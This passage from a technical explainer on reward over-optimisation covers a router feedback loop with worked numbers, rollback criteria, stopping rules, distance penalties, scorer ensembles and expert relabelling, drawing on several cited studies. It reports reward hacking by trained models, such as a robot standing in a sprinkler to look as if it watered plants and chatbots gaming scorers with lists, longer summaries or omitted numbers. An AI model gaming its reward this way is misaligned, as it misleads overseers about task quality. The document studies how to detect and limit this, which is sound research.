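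After each round, the developers retrain the controller on the logs. Meanwhile, people notice the weak spot. Fraudsters whose claims pass a hasty check, for example, will submit more of them. Each high-stakes query that gets cheap computation attracts two more in the next round, which take the place of easy ones. If $\alpha_t$ is the high-stakes share in round $t$, and $k_t$ the fraction of high-stakes queries that get cheap computation, then until the share reaches 1,

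$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t\,(1 + 2k_t)$$

| Round | High-stakes queries | Easy queries handled cheaply | High-stakes queries handled cheaply | High-stakes failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 60% | 20% | 100 | 0.963 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 80% | 50% | 245 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 95% | 80% | 700 | 0.971 |

In round 1, 200 of 1,000 high-stakes queries get little computation. Of these, 60 fail, as do 40 of the other 800. The 200 attract 400 more high-stakes queries, which brings the total to 1,400 in round 2. Of those, 700 get little computation and 245 fail. The 700 attract another 1,400, so round 3 has 2,800 high-stakes queries, of which 2,240 get little computation and 700 fail.

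Both updates look like improvements when scored on the previous round's logs, with gains of about 0.007 and then 0.005. The score on live traffic also rises each time, but high-stakes failures increase from 100 to 700 over the two updates. Cheaper handling alone would have raised failures to 250, and the extra traffic accounts for the other 450. If the developers then leave the controller unchanged, round 4 brings 7,280 high-stakes queries and 1,820 failures, and the average score finally falls to 0.961.

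A held-out group would reveal much, but not all, of this harm. In round 3, a small group still using the first controller would have 280 high-stakes failures per 100,000 queries, because it receives the same changed traffic. If everyone had kept the first controller, there would have been only 196. Comparison with the held-out group would therefore show 420 extra failures instead of the true 504.

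The argument depends on whether savings attract high-stakes queries. Fraudsters have a reason to return to a weak spot, but a patient who gets a careless answer may leave. The high-stakes share would then shrink, and the people harmed would disappear from the logs. There is no known 2026 test of the model. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a related loop, in which a router rarely sends some type of query to the better model, so later training data contain few examples of that model succeeding on it. None of the systems they reviewed addresses this, since all trained on fixed data. Sending a small random share of queries to the expensive model would supply the missing examples.

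Averages can hide such harm even without a loop. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model meets a target of 99% average accuracy but fails on every question about one kind of drug interaction. They suggest setting a minimum quality for each segment of traffic, or sending protected segments to the stronger model regardless of cost. OpenAI began testing something similar in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system might switch to a reasoning model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics.

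### When to measure and when to roll back

Developers should measure the target before and after every update, and on a schedule between them, because users can change even when the controller doesn't. The right interval depends on how much harm could build up before the next check. In round 2 of the toy model, the new controller causes 105 more high-stakes failures than the old one would on the same traffic. If each round is a day, a weekly check could allow 735 extra failures, compared with 105 for a daily check.

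Each check also needs enough cases. An examiner needs about 330 high-stakes cases per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 17.5%. When such cases make up 1.4% of traffic, a purely random sample would need about 24,000 queries per version. It takes less work to sample likely high-stakes cases at a higher, known rate and correct for this when estimating overall figures. The number of labels can also vary with need. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that stops requesting labels once more labels couldn't change its choice or wouldn't be worth collecting. It also checks labels periodically to detect when its earlier evidence is out of date.

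Frequent checks produce false alarms. If ten independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Lowering each check's chance to 0.5% keeps the total below 5%, but makes real harm harder to detect. If the possible harm is mild, the developer can instead confirm an alarm on a fresh sample before acting.

The developer should write down the conditions for a rollback before the release. One is that the target falls below its level in the held-out group by more than an agreed margin. Another is that any protected segment falls below its minimum, even if the average and the proxy are still rising. In the toy model, a 15% limit on high-stakes failures would trigger a rollback in round 2, when the rate reaches 17.5%, whereas the average score would give no warning until round 4. Stating these limits as error rates is safer than stating them as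 a percentage of the old score. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that keeping 95% of a 99% accuracy allows errors to rise from 1% to nearly 6%.

Sometimes the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If leaving a harmful version in use would cost $H$, and withdrawing a good one would cost $C$, a rollback has the lower expected cost when the probability of harm exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If $H$ is nine times $C$, the threshold is 10%. The same reasoning applies to delaying a launch. The GPT-4o testers' unease proved very little, but it might have met such a threshold.

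A rollback restores the old controller, but not the old users or traffic. If the developers in the toy model restore the first controller after round 3, it still faces 7,280 high-stakes queries in round 4 and fails on 728 of them, slightly more than the bad controller did the round before. The proper comparison is with the 1,820 failures that would have occurred without the rollback, since a before-and-after comparison would make the rollback look like a failure.

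## Deciding how hard to optimise

A rollback removes a bad release, but the developer still has to decide how hard to optimise the next version. They can stop earlier, keep the controller closer to its reference, lower scores that look uncertain, or buy better labels. Each option requires the developer to know something in advance, and each gives up performance when harder optimisation would have helped.

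### Stopping early

A developer with a held-out measure of the target can measure each saved copy of the controller and keep the one that scores highest. Without such a measure, the developer has to decide when to stop optimising from the proxy alone. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for this case, which needs an upper bound on the angle between proxy and target.

The rule uses their geometric picture, in which controllers are points and rewards are directions. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the controller's next step. The proxy gain per unit of distance is then $|R|\cos\varphi$, where $|R|$ is the gain from moving straight along the proxy's direction. If the target's direction lies within $\theta$ of the proxy's, the angle between the target and the step is at most $\varphi + \theta$. The target can fall only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees,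 which happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The developer should therefore stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\text{distance moved}} < |R|\sin\theta$$

With a bound of 30 degrees, this means stopping when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest possible rate. An ideal optimiser gains less and less proxy per unit of distance, so every later step would fail the test too. Stopping here therefore gives the highest target value that the developer can guarantee along that path. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its corollary is correct.)

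In the earlier example of an optimiser sliding along a wall, the angle between proxy and target was 60 degrees, so the threshold is 0.87. The slide that lowered the target gained 0.5 of proxy per unit moved, so the rule would have prevented it. The slide that raised the target gained 0.98, so the rule would have allowed it. But if the wall's perpendicular were 30 degrees from the proxy on the side away from the target, the slide would raise the target by a full unit per unit moved. The rule would still forbid it, because it would again gain only 0.5 of proxy.

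Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in their small simulated worlds, where they could calculate the angle exactly. It prevented every drop in the target, but usually gave up some of the target value that full optimisation would have reached:

| World | Mean loss (%) | Median loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 10 | 0.1 |
| Branching trees | 20 | 10 |
| Grid | 29 | 21 |
| Grid with a preferred path | 41 | 36 |
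| Grid with a cliff edge | 44 | 44 |

These figures are for one of two training methods, and the other gave similar results. Most cases had no drop to prevent, so in those the rule could only do harm. Even where there was a drop, stopping early did not always help. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those cases, and it implies that early stopping neither helped nor hurt when the drop was about 0.21, on a scale where the worst controller scores 0 and the best scores 1. The line explains only 23% of the variation, so the 0.21 figure is a rough guide.

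If the bound $\theta$ is too large, the developer stops optimising too soon, but if it is too small, the target can fall as far as it would have with no stopping rule. For a large controller, the developer also has to estimate the distances from sample runs, which is slow and gives noisy results.

A developer can also use the rule to decide when to gather more information. Karwowski and colleagues propose using that information to improve the proxy each time the rule stops training, which reduces the angle $\theta$ and lets training continue. They prove that this method reaches the best controller if $\theta$ eventually shrinks to zero, but they haven't tested it on a realistic task.

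### Staying near the reference controller

A developer can instead let training run and penalise distance from the reference controller. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan base their version of this penalty on their definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate positively with the target over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and the optimised controller must do worse on the target than that policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never plausible proxies, such as the target with its sign reversed. In the traffic task, average speed meets this requirement because it correlates with shorter commutes when cars drive as people normally do.

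This definition leads to a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the target plus an error that is uncorrelated with the target and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Let $s$ be the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. By the inequality used for the drawer planner, the error can contribute at most $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$ to the proxy's gain, so

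$$\text{target gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - s\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a controller that moves a distance of 1 and gains 0.9 on the proxy must gain at least 0.38 on the target. If it moves a distance of 2 and gains 1.1, the target might fall by 0.13.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Moving further then improves the objective only while the proxy gain per unit of distance exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The correlation $r$ is the cosine of an angle and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is its sine, so this condition is nearly the same as the stopping rule. The main difference is that their distance measure gives more weight to changes that take the controller into situations the base policy rarely visits.

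### Penalising states as well as actions

The penalty that developers usually apply to language models compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. For a controller that acts many times, small changes in those probabilities can add up. Suppose a robot on a narrow bridge steps left or right with equal probability, and training changes this to 60% right. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per step. But after 100 steps, the robot is on average 20 steps to the right, while the reference controller typically ends up within about 10 steps of its starting point.

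Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in the insulin simulator. In their version, the target is the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy took similar individual actions, but it moved the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee a lower bound on the change in the target.

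A designer can penalise differences between the controller and the base policy in how often they visit each state and take each action there. Calculating these differences directly is infeasible in a large environment, so the designer trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and uses its output to set the penalty. This also requires fresh runs of both policies.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. In the tomato task, a robot is meant to water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

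| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

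Without a penalty, every controller did worse than its base policy. Penalising actions alone brought no real improvement over the base policy on COVID or insulin. Penalising both states and actions achieved 84% of the possible gain on traffic and 86% on insulin, where the possible gain is the improvement from training on the target. On COVID it achieved only 11%, probably because good policies there are very different from the base policy. For the chatbot, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because each conversation has a single answer.

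These results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the target has no way to do this. The penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths, so a developer who has to guess the strength is less likely to choose a bad one with them.

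### What a chi-squared penalty adds for language models

Huang and colleagues make a related argument about language models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. If scores range from 0 to $R$, a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ lets training multiply an answer's probability by as much as $e^{R/\lambda}$. A chi-squared penalty of the same strength limits the factor to about $1 + R/\lambda$. With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is about 22,000 for KL and 11 for chi-squared.

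The difference matters for answers that the labels don't cover. In an example adapted from theirs, a model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent answer, worth 1, and a bad answer, worth 0, once in 200 times each, and otherwise gives another worthless answer. The labelled comparisons happen to include neither rare answer, and the scorer confuses the two. Using the drawer planner's straight-line weights for the chi-squared penalty, the results are:

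| $\lambda$ | Bad answer, KL | True value, KL | Bad answer, chi-squared | True value, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.31 | 1% | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 6% | 0.47 |

The KL penalty achieves a value of at most 0.42 at any strength. A strong penalty keeps too many of the worthless answers, and a weak one lets the bad answer dominate. The chi-squared penalty comes close to 0.5, the value of always giving the safe answer, over a wide range of strengths. Neither penalty can help find the excellent answer, because the labels contain no information about it.

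The general guarantee limits how far the trained model can fall short of any other policy the developer might have wanted. This limit is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is $1 + s^2$ for the other policy. If that policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives half the time, $C$ is 2. If the reference model gives the answer once in 200 times, $C$ is 200, and the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons. The known guarantees for ordinary KL-penalised methods depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, even when the developer only wants to match a well-covered one.

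Huang and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the ideal penalised policy. They also say it is unclear how to choose the best $\lambda$ from data, since it depends on unknown quantities. The chi-squared penalty's advantage may be small in practice. On the chatbot task above, it scored 16.94 and the KL penalty scored 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

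A developer can apply the same idea without retraining. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues replace best-of-n sampling with a procedure that randomly accepts or rejects sampled answers so that the result follows chi-squared weights. As the number of samples grew, accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell under best-of-n, but levelled off under their procedure. They also prove that for any such method, there are cases in which it falls short of a policy with coverage $C$ by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. With an error of 0.1 and a $C$ of 400, the shortfall is at least half a point on a scale that might run only from 0 to 1. More computation can't remove this shortfall, but a better scorer can reduce it.

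### Distrusting scores that scorers disagree on

A distance penalty discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, including improvements. Training several scorers and distrusting a score only when they disagree is more selective, and looked promising in 2023.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five scorers on the same labels with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A 7-billion-parameter gold scorer supplied the labels and judged the results. With 25% of the labels deliberately flipped, best-of-n sampling still over-optimised when it used the mean. It didn't with either of the other two methods, even at 12,500 samples, and their final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single scorer.

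Under reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single scorer needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. The cautious scores' result was encouraging because fine-tuning five copies of a small scorer takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 scorers per task and model size. The scorers had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet they gave different scores to the answers that optimisation produced, especially when the scorers came from different pretraining runs.

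Scorers from separate pretraining runs provided more useful variety than scorers from a single run. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen with one scorer beat those from the unoptimised model 85.3% of the time. Using five scorers from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from separate runs raised it to 90%. Reaching 90% required pretraining five models.

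Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members gave high scores to the same feature. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the labelled data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the source text. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

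Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles of scorers can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the controller into regions where all the scorers extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose each scorer's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent private part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five scorers reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more can't bring it below 1. Disagreement between the scorers reflects only the private parts, so it can't be used to estimate the shared error.

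Later work supports this account. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the optimised model approaches the optimum for the scorers' shared, biased average. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward curve than a single evaluator, but accuracy on school maths problems still fell late in training while the group's reward kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error, partly because all the scorers came from one language model. Agreement between scorers is therefore only a weak reason to trust a score, although disagreement is still a good reason to distrust it.

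### Buying labels where the controller is now

New labels can correct a shared mistake if they come from a person or model that doesn't make it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to do this when expert judgement is scarce. They trained a model against a proxy, collected expert judgements of its current output, updated the proxy, and resumed training.

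In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for alignment research projects. Stronger Claude models served as the expert, and each proxy was a copy of the model in training. Ye and Benton also trained both models directly on expert scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. The table shows how much of the improvement from this direct training each protocol achieved, and how many times fewer judgements it needed.

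| Protocol | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Grading guide rewritten from expert feedback | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Proxy retrained on a small budget | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Proxy retrained on a large budget | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the grading guide saved the most judgements but soon stopped helping, and on the experiment plans it did no better than never updating the proxy. Retraining the proxy worked much better. The never-updated proxy also used the expert's judgement, since the expert checked the model every 50 to 100 steps so that training could stop near the peak.

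Those checks can require more expert judgements than the feedback itself. In the story setting, each grading guide drew on only 10 judgements, but choosing among candidate guides took 800, and each check for over-optimisation took 100. Ye and Benton checked often because they found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse and began at different points even in runs that used identical data.

The expert's written comments also seemed to improve the proxy. A proxy trained on the expert's scores alone over-optimised within 200 steps after every update, although it had as many judgements as the large budget allowed. A proxy trained on comments without scores did as well as one trained on both. However, the score-only proxy gave a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, which may explain part of the gap. Asking the expert about the outputs on which the proxy was most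 uncertain or most wrong did not produce a better proxy than asking about randomly chosen outputs.

The experts in this study were language models, which do not tire, and most methods were run only once or twice. A human expert's judgements may be harder for a proxy to imitate. However, labelling the controller's current behaviour also fixed the drawer planner, a very different system, using synthetic labels, which supports the idea.

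### Choosing a response

The options differ most in what a developer has to know before using them:

| Response | What the developer must know | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the measured peak | The target's value at many points in training | Repeated measurement |
| Stop by the angle rule | An upper bound on the angle between proxy and target | A mean loss of 10–44% in small worlds |
| Penalise distance from the reference | That the reference is competent, and how well the proxy tracks the target there | Little gain when good behaviour is far from the reference |
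| Distrust disagreement | That the scorers' errors are mostly independent | Several scorers, and no protection from shared errors |
| Label current behaviour | A judge who doesn't share the proxy's mistakes | Expert time for every update and check |

The two sampling-based rules described earlier fit the same scheme. Bakshi and Bose's calibrated search rule penalises distance and uses 100 ranked pairs to set the strength of the penalty. The law relating labels to a KL budget suggests how large a move a given number of comparisons can justify.

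Distance penalties need the least new information, because a developer can estimate the correlation once, from behaviour already known to be acceptable. They suit a controller that is already good and would be dangerous if it got worse. A weak controller that stays close to the reference will stay weak, so the money is better spent on labels.

Caution reduces performance whenever the proxy's errors are harmless. For example, a developer who refused to search on the robot arm's window task because of the drawer result would have missed a real improvement. This loss is easy to overlook because a controller that could have been better produces no incident to investigate.

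How much caution is worthwhile depends largely on whether the developer can undo a step. In a simulator, or in training with a held-out measure of the target, optimising past the target's peak wastes only some computation and a few measurements, and the developer can restore an earlier copy of the controller. It therefore makes sense to keep optimising until the target clearly falls. When nobody can measure the target, or when the controller can do damage during testing, the developer may discover the peak only from the harm done beyond it. It may then be reasonable to stop early, even if that means giving up a third of the possible gain.
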